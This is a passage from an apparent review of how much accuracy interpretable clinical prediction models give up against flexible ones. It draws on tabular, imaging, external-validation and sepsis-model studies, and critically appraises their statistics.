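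The networks did better in the random designs. Each network beat the regression by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of them, mostly those with small samples and many features, and was never worse by that much. On four sets of real patient data, all the models made large errors when the outcome was much more or less common in the new patients than in the old ones. Re-estimating two numbers on 500 local patients removed most of the error, for example reducing it from about 0.20 to about 0.02 in stroke patients.

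### What a readable model costs

The cost of interpretability is easiest to see when researchers put a good readable model and a good flexible one through the same validation.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models using nested cross-validation on 40 tables, not all of them medical. The explainable boosting machine, a generalized additive model that fits its curves by boosting, had the highest average AUC at 0.919, while LightGBM and XGBoost both had 0.917. On the 24 tables with real data, LightGBM was ahead by 0.001. The paper's own, more compact models were 0.006 to 0.014 behind the leaders, which it describes as a trade-off between compactness and performance.

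Additive models don't always match boosted trees. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes many general data sets on which they trailed XGBoost. Letting each feature's curve differ between subgroups, so that the effect of blood pressure could, for instance, have one shape in smokers and another in non-smokers, closed a median of 31% of the gap in classification tasks. Models that also had surfaces for pairs of features often did better still, though a surface is harder to read than a curve. The gap therefore came at least partly from interactions, which a plain additive model can't represent.

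Three clinical studies compared models that a hospital might realistically choose between. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* re-estimated the cut-offs and whole-number points of SOFA, a points score for organ failure in intensive care, and tested the result on hospitals left out of the fitting. *Advancing a machine learning-based decision support tool for pre-hospital assessment of dyspnoea* studied patients whom ambulance crews saw for breathlessness. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* studied people with both diabetes and cardiovascular disease.

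| Task | Readable model | AUC | Flexible model | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | Re-estimated points score | 0.811 | XGBoost | 0.818 | 0.007 |
| Breathlessness | Logistic regression | 0.79 | Gradient boosting | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Long hospital stay, internal validation | Logistic regression | 0.743 | XGBoost | 0.753 | 0.010 |
| Long hospital stay, external validation | Logistic regression | 0.728 | XGBoost | 0.728 | 0.000 |

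The organ-failure study also tested a penalized logistic regression, which had an AUC of only 0.775. If this had been their only interpretable model, the researchers would have concluded that interpretability lowered the AUC by 0.043. The points score closed more than four fifths of that gap, probably because its cut-offs let the risk rise in steps, while the regression could fit only a straight line. AutoScore, a program that builds scorecards automatically, did just as well, with an AUC of 0.810.

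For breathlessness, the ambulance service's existing triage scores had an AUC of 0.71. Replacing them with any of the new models raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.09, and choosing boosting over regression added another 0.01 or 0.02. The boosted model did better mostly at thresholds that catch nearly all the serious cases, which are the thresholds an ambulance crew would want to use. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it may slightly understate the boosted model's value.

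In the hospital-stay study, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.819 on the patients used for fitting, and the regression had an AUC of about 0.746 on the same patients. Those figures alone would misleadingly suggest that choosing the regression lowers the AUC by about 0.07.

The usual readable model for events that happen over time is Cox regression, in which each feature multiplies the rate of events by a fixed factor, as in the heart-failure scorecard. Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, compared it with a random survival forest and the neural network DeepHit, using nested cross-validation repeated ten times. They also tried Cox-Lasso, which adds a penalty that drops weak features. The table gives the concordance index of the Cox model they used as the baseline and of whichever flexible model did better.

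| Outcome | Patients | Events | Features | Cox | Best flexible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New type 2 diabetes | 5,957 | 456 | 13 | 0.752 | 0.747 | −0.01 |
| Death, diabetic foot ulcer | 253 | 92 | 10 | 0.724 | 0.718 | −0.01 |
| Death after heart attack | 500 | 215 | 16 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.00 |
| Death, severely ill in hospital | 8,873 | 6,036 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.609 | 0.04 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 285 | 34 | 55 | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.06 |
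| Death, head and neck cancer | 451 | 56 | 107 | 0.611 | 0.719 | 0.11 |

The last two gaps are the largest in any of these clinical studies, but they are less certain than they look because Shamsutdinova and colleagues tested them with an ordinary paired t-test across repeats of cross-validation on the same patients, which exaggerates significance. The Alzheimer's figures also depend on 34 people who developed the disease. The choice of readable model mattered too. Ordinary Cox regression scored only 0.558 on the Alzheimer's data, and adding a penalty raised that by 0.154, more than twice the gap that remained. None of the Cox models included curves or interactions, and the researchers left additive and rule-based models to future work.

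### Giving interpretability a score

Researchers can measure accuracy by counting, but to plot a trade-off they also need a number for interpretability. Da Silva Filho, Falcão and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Tuberculosis Treatment Abandonment Prediction*, calculated one. They predicted which of 103,846 tuberculosis patients in the state of São Paulo would stop treatment early, and scored each method with

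I = 0.30 T + 0.25 D + 0.20 A + 0.25 P,

where T stands for transparency, D for decomposability (roughly, whether each part of the model makes sense alone), A for algorithmic transparency (whether people understand the fitting procedure) and P for the quality of post hoc explanations. These are some of their results. F1 combines, at one threshold, the share of cases the model catches and the share of its alarms that are right.

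| Method | Interpretability | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.723 | 0.850 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.774 | 0.870 |
| "XAI-enhanced" model, with SHAP and LIME explanations | 0.95 | 0.771 | 0.837 |

SHAP calculates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around one patient's prediction. Da Silva Filho and colleagues concluded that adding them resolves the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because the third method was as interpretable as a regression and almost as accurate as XGBoost.

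A black box can't score 0.95 under their own formula. Post hoc explanations can raise only P, which has a weight of 0.25, so XGBoost, which starts from 0.20, could reach 0.45 at most. A score of 0.95 requires an average of at least 0.93 on the other three parts, and only a model that people can already follow should score that high. The main text doesn't identify who rated the four parts or which model was explained. The explained model had a slightly lower AUC than the logistic regression, which needs no second method to explain it.

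Some of the study's figures also conflict. The ensemble that combines all the study's methods has an interpretability of 0.65 in the text and 0.72 in the tables. The text lists the regression's sensitivity as 68%, but the counts beside it, 1,247 cases caught and 832 missed, work out to 60%.

Even with consistent figures, a score like this would mostly reflect its raters' opinion of a type of model. The researchers kept 78 features, and a regression with 78 coefficients gets 0.95, so it is hard to see what score would be left for a card with six rows. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) improves on this by tying each component of its scores to a specific test. But it treats interpretability as one of six dimensions with adjustable weights, and the ranking of models changes between its two examples, iron deficiency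 and heart failure, so a model can move up the list because someone changed a weight.

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) notes that there is no consensus on how to compare interpretability across methods. Counting a model's rows, leaves or features gives the same answer whoever does it, but it doesn't show whether a doctor understands the features. To find that out, researchers have to give the model to doctors and see whether they can predict its output or find its mistakes.

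### When to expect a gap

Flexible models outperform simple ones most clearly when a simple formula can't express the true effects. Shamsutdinova and colleagues simulated patients with four features and developed models on 200 to 5,000 records. When the true effects were straight lines, Cox regression always performed better, though its lead shrank as the data grew. When the effects were curved or included interactions, the flexible models performed better from about 500 patients. Curved effects alone shouldn't require a black box, since a scorecard or an additive model can represent them given enough data. Strong interactions among several features are harder to fit into a readable model.

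Small cohorts used to favor simpler models, because flexible models need more data. Hu cites an estimate that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per feature as logistic regression to perform stably. By that rule, a hospital with a few hundred records should use regression. The rule is weaker for pretrained networks, which have already learned patterns from millions of other tables. In the random simulations, they outperformed regression mostly in small samples, and their high rankings on hospital records were on the smaller data sets. Boosted trees tend to match or pass them as the cohort grows.

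The advantage of flexible models over plain regression generally grows with the number of features. In the six Cox comparisons, flexible models had no clear advantage on three of the four data sets with 10 to 16 features, but a large one on the two with 55 and 107. Those two data sets also included measurements from scans, and a Cox model built on dozens of image measurements may be no easier for a doctor to interpret than a random forest. The pretrained networks have their own difficulties with hundreds of features.

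Noise tends to shrink the gap, for reasons given by the theory of Rashomon sets. Hu lists noise, modest samples and few features among the traits of clinical data that favour logistic regression. But a gap can remain even when the outcome is noisy. Deaths among the severely ill hospital patients were very hard to predict, with a concordance index of 0.61 at best, yet the forest, which had 6,036 deaths to learn from, was still 0.04 ahead.

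Developers can measure how much a flexible model adds on their own data. Shamsutdinova and colleagues averaged the predictions of a Cox model and a flexible model, using cross-validation to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for the flexible one. A weight near zero means that the flexible model adds almost nothing to the Cox model. In simulations, the weight was below 0.1 when the true effects were straight lines and above 0.9 when they were not. On real patients, the forest's weight averaged 0.14 for diabetes and 0.20 for death after a heart attack, but it was above 0.7 for the severely ill patients and the head and neck cancers.

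## Head-to-head comparisons on medical images

A table of patient records has named columns, so an interpretable model only has to combine them in a way a doctor can follow. An image has only pixels, which mean nothing individually. A neural network learns its own features from them. Its early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures and shapes, and the last one describes the whole image with several hundred numbers. A logistic regression on those numbers is a short formula, but a doctor can't follow it because none of the numbers has a name.

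Developers who want an interpretable image model therefore have to control what its features mean. Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks change the features, whereas heat maps and other post hoc explanations leave them as they were. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) presents both types of model as ways to use deep networks in medicine without giving up transparency, but reports no measurements on images. There is some theoretical reason to doubt that they can match the accuracy of more flexible models, because recognising a visible lesion involves little noise, so a flexible model can keep improving.

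### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages, with a third step for the clinician:

1. A neural network takes the image and gives a number for each of a short list of findings that a radiologist would name, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint.
2. A smaller model computes the diagnosis from those numbers alone.
3. A clinician who disagrees with a finding can replace its number, and the smaller model recomputes the diagnosis.

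*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to convert an ordinary network into one that predicts findings and then uses them to predict the diagnosis. Developers resize one of the network's layers to have one unit per finding and add a penalty for disagreeing with radiologists' ratings of those findings. They can train the findings stage and the diagnosis stage separately or jointly. In joint training, a weight λ sets how much the findings count relative to the diagnosis, and a small λ lets the network depart from the radiologists' ratings to improve the diagnosis.

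Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research cohort. The 36,369 images came from 4,172 patients, and no patient was in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The test set had 11,320 images of 1,295 patients. The task was to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten findings. Because the outcome is a grade, they reported the root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of an error in grades, instead of an AUC.

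| Model | Error in grades (± 2 standard deviations across training runs) |
|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately on true ratings | 0.435 ± 0.024 |
| Black box | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Black box that also learned to predict the findings | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

The bottleneck model made slightly smaller errors than the black box, but it had also learned from radiologists' ratings of ten findings per image. Training the black box on the same ratings closed about two thirds of the gap. The ± figures cover only random variation in training.

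Knee arthritis is also an unusually favourable case, because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so predicting the grade from them loses little information. Koh and colleagues ran the same comparison on photographs of 200 bird species, with attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The joint bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of the photographs and the black box 17.5%, or 16.2% if it also learned the attributes.

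On the X-rays, replacing just two predicted findings with the radiologists' ratings lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This was a simulation using stored ratings, with no radiologist making corrections live.

The model is only partly interpretable, because the stage that turns pixels into findings is still a black box. In the knee model, the stage that turns findings into a grade was also a small neural network. In its place, a linear formula did about as well before corrections but benefited less from them, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

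### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored patches from training images. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for breast masses on mammograms. It classifies the margin of a mass as circumscribed (smooth and sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating outward), and then estimates the chance of cancer:

1. The early layers of VGG-16, an image network from 2014, turn the picture into a 14 × 14 grid. Each of the 196 cells holds 512 numbers that describe one part of the picture.
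2. The model stores 11 prototypes, each taken from one cell of a training image and belonging to one margin type.
3. For every prototype, the model measures the squared distance d to each cell and converts it to a similarity of about log((d + 1)/d). A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives 0.1.
4. The model averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype.
5. It multiplies these averages by weights and adds them up, which gives a score for each margin type.
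6. A linear formula turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer.

A radiologist can see which part of the border the model matched, which earlier mass it matched it to, and how much the match added to the score. She can also question the final formula, which multiplies the circumscribed score by −16, the indistinct score by −10 and the spiculated score by +6. Radiologists usually treat an indistinct margin as suspicious, so the −10 is surprising, although it may only reflect how the three scores vary together. She can't check by reading whether two patches are similar for a medical reason, because the distance between them depends on 512 unnamed numbers.

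Barnett and colleagues started with 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University. They used 73% of the images they kept for training, 12% for validation and 15% for testing. No patient in the test set also appeared in the training or validation sets. The table gives AUCs with 95% intervals.

| Task | Test images | Prototype network | VGG-16 black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of margin | 78 | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) |
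| Cancer | 75 | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) |

Barnett and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on margins, and their figures support this. But the black box scored 0.03 higher on cancer, the outcome that matters to the patient, and radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer reached 0.91. The test set is far too small to show whether this gap is real. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take roughly 430 to 860 test images by the formula for paired comparisons of accuracy, depending on how often the models disagree.

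The black box, VGG-16, had an unfair advantage because the researchers kept the version from the training round with the highest accuracy on the test images. But unlike the prototype network, it could not learn from a radiologist's detailed drawings on 30 images, which marked the relevant parts of the margin. The drawings changed which parts of the images the prototype network relied on. About 94% of the area that most influenced it lay inside the lesion, compared with about half for VGG-16.

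The comparison also excludes more than half of the masses that the hospital saw, so the reported accuracy doesn't apply to them. It left out 579 of the 1,136 images because other tissue obscured the margin and another 41 because they had a rare margin type, which left 516.

### AsymMirai and Mirai

The largest of the early comparisons concerns the risk of developing breast cancer within one to five years. Mirai, a black box trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, passes the four standard views of the breasts through a convolutional network and uses a transformer, a second large network, to combine the results. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that Mirai relied on differences between the left and right breasts. To test this, they replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai predicted a low risk every time, even when the images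 contained a lesion that needed attention.

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a subtraction. It lines up the left and right breasts, measures how much the network's features differ at each location, and finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two viewing angles. The risk score is the average of those two differences. A doctor can see which areas produced the score, although the features it subtracts are unnamed.

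Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on patients from Emory University's breast imaging collection and compared both models on a separate group of 16,314 patients from the same collection, 236 of whom developed cancer.

| Risk within | Patients with enough follow-up | AsymMirai AUC (95% interval) | Mirai AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
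| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |

The AsymMirai paper describes AsymMirai and Mirai as performing similarly and notes that their confidence intervals overlap. But the paired test gave P = 0.002 for one year and P < 0.001 for the other periods, so AsymMirai's loss of 0.04 to 0.05 is real. It may be an underestimate, because the test patients came from Emory, and AsymMirai had trained on Emory patients while Mirai had not.

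The loss in accuracy differed by age. In women under 50, the three-year AUCs were 0.69 and 0.71, a difference that chance could easily explain. In women aged 50 to 70, they were 0.67 and 0.73. Both models did worse for African American patients than for white patients, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to the shared convolutional network, trained mostly on other groups.

The AsymMirai paper also reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients in whom the model had highlighted nearly the same spot at successive screenings. Mirai can't be used this way because it doesn't point to a location. But only five of these patients developed cancer, for which the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.08, so the reported interval of 0.86 to 0.97 looks too narrow.

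Rudin, a leading advocate of interpretable models, is a co-author of both the AsymMirai and the breast-mass papers, so she has herself measured a clear loss of accuracy. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) builds on the asymmetry measure but replaces the simple model with a larger network that follows changes across screenings. *Mammo-FM* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of both Mirai and AsymMirai to their old convolutional network, and describes versions of each that use a newer network trained on mammograms and their written reports.

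### Lung nodules: one task, three networks

Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, measured how much a bottleneck reduced the accuracy of several networks under the same conditions. They used CT images of 764 lung nodules from 348 patients, with five-fold cross-validation split by patient, and averaged AUCs over three training runs of each model. The concept models predicted six findings, such as spiculation and lobulation, then used logistic regression to compute the chance of malignancy from those predictions.

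| Type of network | Black box | Concept bottleneck | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.063 |
| Vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.004 |
| Mamba, which reads image patches in sequence | 0.869 | 0.843 | 0.026 |

The bottleneck significantly lowered the convolutional network's accuracy in all three runs, but the vision transformer's in none. A team that tested only one of these networks would have concluded that the bottleneck lowers accuracy a great deal or not at all, depending on which it chose. Across all three networks, accuracy was about 0.035 lower with the bottleneck (0.872 against 0.908). The transformer seemed to lose no accuracy mainly because its black-box version was weaker.

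With 764 nodules, about a third of them malignant, each AUC has a standard error of around 0.015. A paired comparison can therefore easily detect a difference of 0.06 and might detect one of 0.03. Before running the experiments, Parveen and Zia predicted a loss of at most 0.01 to 0.02 for their Mamba model, and they report that they were wrong. None of the black boxes was especially strong, since they were given only one 64 × 64 slice of each nodule. A stronger one might have widened the gap.

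Parveen and Zia labelled a nodule malignant if radiologists had rated it as probably malignant, without requiring a biopsy, and they excluded the nodules that the radiologists found hardest to classify. The radiologists' ratings of the six findings came from the same database. The findings and the diagnosis therefore came from the same kind of judgement, much as in the knee study, which makes it more striking that the findings left out some information that the convolutional network could use.

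One plausible omission is nodule size, which radiologists take seriously but none of the six findings covers. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) includes size as a named input alongside eight predicted findings, and also tests a model that uses size alone. Comparing against the size-only model is useful because a concept model that barely outperforms it has gained little from its concepts.

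The predicted findings were also unreliable. Their rank correlation with radiologists' average ratings was 0.51 for the two better networks and 0.41 for Mamba. In the knee study, the ordinary correlation was about 0.85. A radiologist would often disagree with a predicted finding, such as high spiculation in a nodule, and would have to correct many findings before the diagnosis rested on what she sees.

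### Medical image foundation models

Developers pretrain image foundation models, the counterpart of the tabular ones, on huge collections of images. Researchers often freeze such a model, use it to extract features and train only a small model on top. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, compared many image foundation models on five tasks, four of them with public data. For skin lesions, blood cells and bone marrow, they used balanced accuracy, the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Rare diseases therefore count as much as common ones. For chest X-rays, they used the average AUC over 14 findings, multiplied by 100.

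| Model | Skin | Blood cells | Bone marrow | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box: linear model on frozen features | 71.1 | 96.6 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
| Black box: attention-based model on frozen features | 76.4 | 98.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Prototypes on frozen features (PIP-Net) | 69.6 | 97.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Prototypes, whole network retrained (ProtoViT) | 76.6 | 99.3 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Concepts described in words (LF-CBM) | 65.5 | 93.6 | 50.6 | 79.7 |
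| Concepts in words plus a residual (PCBM-h) | 77.9 | 97.6 | 67.3 | 80.2 |
| Sparse dictionary (DN-CBM) | 66.5 | 96.2 | 55.5 | 79.2 |
| DDxBasis | 86.1 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published specialised models | 85.3–87.5 | 98.9–99.0 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

Whether interpretability costs accuracy depends heavily on which models are compared. ProtoViT beats the linear model on every task, but the attention-based model beats it on chest X-rays and nearly matches it on skin. DDxBasis beats every frozen black box in the table. Compared with specialised models, it is level on skin, ahead on bone marrow and 1 to 3 points behind on chest X-rays. Those published models used other protocols, sometimes with sharper images, so the last row is only a rough guide. Another limitation is that Huang and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own model.

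The rows also use different foundation models. LF-CBM, PCBM-h and DN-CBM used MedSigLIP, which was trained on medical images and text, while the black boxes used DINOv3, which was trained on everyday photographs. This difference may partly explain the concept models' good chest scores.

DDxBasis learns 144 visual units without any concept labels and adds up their evidence to get each diagnosis. It then sorts the units into four to six axes, each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses, such as melanoma against benign lesions that resemble it. This regrouping doesn't change accuracy because it only adds the same terms in a different order. One to three axes usually account for 80% of the evidence for a decision, which would otherwise take 15 to 27 units. The sum is exact, but the step from pixels to units is still opaque. A second AI model named the axes, and no blinded clinicians have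 checked the names yet.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each number in a network's internal description of an image usually mixes several patterns. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. Researchers train it to reconstruct the numbers by combining a few features from a large dictionary. If the separation works, each feature stands for one recognisable pattern, and a linear model can use the features as its inputs. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method from language models to general vision models.

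Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to medical foundation models. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the full representation's performance on downstream tasks. A doctor could read that many features, and a language model could describe them in words. But even in the best case, the loss is large for a clinical model. If performance were measured by AUC, for example, a score of 0.90 would fall to 0.79.

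The sparse-dictionary row in the table, DN-CBM, uses the same idea with more features. It scored below even the linear black box on skin, blood cells and bone marrow, and above it only on chest X-rays. The concept model in *AnyBottle* (2026) came closer, scoring within two points of the black-box "teacher" it learned from on skin lesions while using a small set of concepts. However, the paper describes that teacher as weak, which makes it easy to match.

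### What the concept labels cost

The knee, breast and lung models all needed radiologists to label findings as well as diagnoses. Labeling findings is expensive, but it can reduce the number of images needed. In the knee study, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the black box trained on all of it. The extra labeling might be worthwhile for a hospital with few patients and willing radiologists, but one with a million archived scans and no labeled findings would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

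Label-free methods use an image–text model to score each picture against a list of medical terms, so they depend on how well that model recognises the terms. On bone marrow cells, MedSigLIP could recognise only 4 of 30 terms for cell shape and structure, and LF-CBM, which relied on those terms, scored 9 points lower than a linear model on unnamed features. PCBM-h compensates for missing concepts with a residual, a second path from the image to the diagnosis that skips the concepts. On chest X-rays, this path carried 35% to 79% of the evidence for the model's decisions, so PCBM-h's score of 80.2 comes partly from a black box.

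### Hidden information in the concept layer

Information beyond the named concepts can also reach the diagnosis without a second path. Suppose a network reports spiculation as a number between 0 and 1 and has no output for size. Training rewards better diagnoses, so the network may learn to report 0.8 instead of 0.7 when the nodule is also large. The number is still labeled spiculation, but it partly encodes size. Researchers call this concept leakage, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) is one of the early papers on it.

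Leakage raises the concept model's accuracy and so hides some of the accuracy lost by using only the named findings. It also makes corrections unsafe. A radiologist who changes 0.8 to 0.7 because the spikes are modest removes the information about size without knowing it. Koh and colleagues saw a sign of this in a knee model trained with λ at 0.01, which gave the findings little weight in training. Replacing the model's findings with the radiologists' ratings made its grades slightly worse.

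Researchers can test for leakage by training a small network, called a probe, to predict one finding from the features a model uses for another. Some success is expected even without leakage because, for example, spiculated nodules also tend to be lobulated. The probe's score therefore needs to be compared with the score that radiologists' own ratings allow. Parveen and Zia made this comparison for their final model and found that the probes' average AUC was only 0.005 higher than with the radiologists' ratings, a difference that chance could explain. They also showed that more than half of a widely used leakage score reflected how poorly a model predicted its own findings, so a high score does not necessarily mean much leakage.

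Their probes tested for leakage between findings, not for extra information about malignancy itself. The corrections gave mixed evidence on the latter. Replacing five of the six predicted findings with radiologists' ratings raised the average AUC from 0.84 to 0.89. But in one of the five folds, the model did better with its own findings than with the radiologists' in all three training runs (0.876 against 0.856 in one comparison). Parveen and Zia could not tell whether the predicted findings contained information about malignancy that the ratings lacked, or whether the radiologists' ratings in that fold were unusual.

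## External validation and trials in routine care

Most studies that compare readable models with flexible ones test both on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A model can perform quite differently at other hospitals, so hospitals that install a model trained elsewhere need to know how it will perform on their own patients.

### What a random split can't show

When one hospital's data are divided by a random split or k-fold cross-validation, the training and test sets share the same scanners, the same habits among doctors ordering tests, and about the same disease prevalence. A pattern that holds only at that hospital will therefore hold in every fold, and neither more folds nor nested cross-validation will reveal it.

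External validation tests a model under different conditions. A specialist heart centre treats fewer patients who have several other illnesses than a general hospital does. If it admits people shortly before surgery, it has no blood results from three days earlier. Its billing codes may cover a different mix of patients. The disease may also be more common or rarer there. If only the disease's frequency differs, the model still ranks patients as well as before, but its predicted risks are too low where the disease is more common and too high where it is rarer.

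Few developers validate their models externally. Grzela, Vivekanantha and colleagues (2026), in *The Application of Machine Learning in Sports Medicine*, reviewed 55 studies, mostly on knee ligament surgery and hip arthroscopy, and found that 96% relied primarily on internal validation. Two studies tested an existing model on new patients, and both reported acceptable performance, though calibration got worse in one. Only 44% of the 55 studies assessed calibration with the usual measures, while 80% reported an AUC or its equivalent. The pattern extends beyond diagnosis. Greß, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction*, found that 12 of 14 studies of programs that extract data from urological cancer records used only internal validation.

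An external score also depends on how good the new labels are. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (2021) reports AUCs that were 5–11% higher on outside images than on the study's own. The human readers had agreed more often about the outside images, so the labels were more consistent. When a score holds steady at a new hospital, the model may therefore be performing worse there, with cleaner labels offsetting the drop.

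### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They put all of each patient's images in the same part of the data split and used 3,807 images from Indiana University's patient-care network only for external testing. The table gives AUCs for pneumonia.

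| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an excellent AUC on the pooled test set but a far lower one at each hospital separately. The pooled AUC is inflated because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient gets the higher score. In about 73% of these pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. In about 2% the hospitals are reversed, and the same model would rank them wrongly. In the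 remaining 25% both patients are from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital doesn't help and the model would be right half the time. Ranking by hospital alone should therefore give an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they did this with the test images.

A network trained to recognise the hospital an image came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

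To test the explanation, they drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test. When the rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the internal score rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana.

Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the estimates from that test are imprecise. The interval for the pooled network runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the drops for the two single-hospital networks could easily be chance. The pooled network scored highest of the three at Indiana, so training on both hospitals may have done no harm. But its performance was overestimated. A developer with a clean, patient-level split would have reported 0.931, while the network scored about 0.82 at Indiana.

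A model's performance can also fall over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) retested a trained network on a larger, more recent set of X-rays. The network's AUC fell from 0.73–0.78, depending on how the images were processed, to 0.65–0.67. The newer set included patients with some immunity, and the mix of ages and disease severity may also have changed.

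### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, built a model into its software to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on. The first version was a penalized logistic regression that Epic had developed on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This was among the simplest kinds of model in use, but Epic kept it proprietary, so it was a black box to the doctors who received its alerts.

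In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalized patients but picked up only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

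Part of the difference came from the labels. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which researchers at the University of Michigan considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

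Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees and predicts sepsis as defined by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after it went live. To compare sites, they set the alert threshold at each one to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

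| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, running silently, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site. Epic changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the local training when it replaced regression with boosted trees, and nobody tested a regression with the same improvements, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the type of model. All four sites had tuned the new version, so the study also doesn't show how it performs without tuning.

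An alert threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer. Michigan also had to exclude 30% of its sepsis encounters, because those patients met the definition in the first hour before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using scores from that period.

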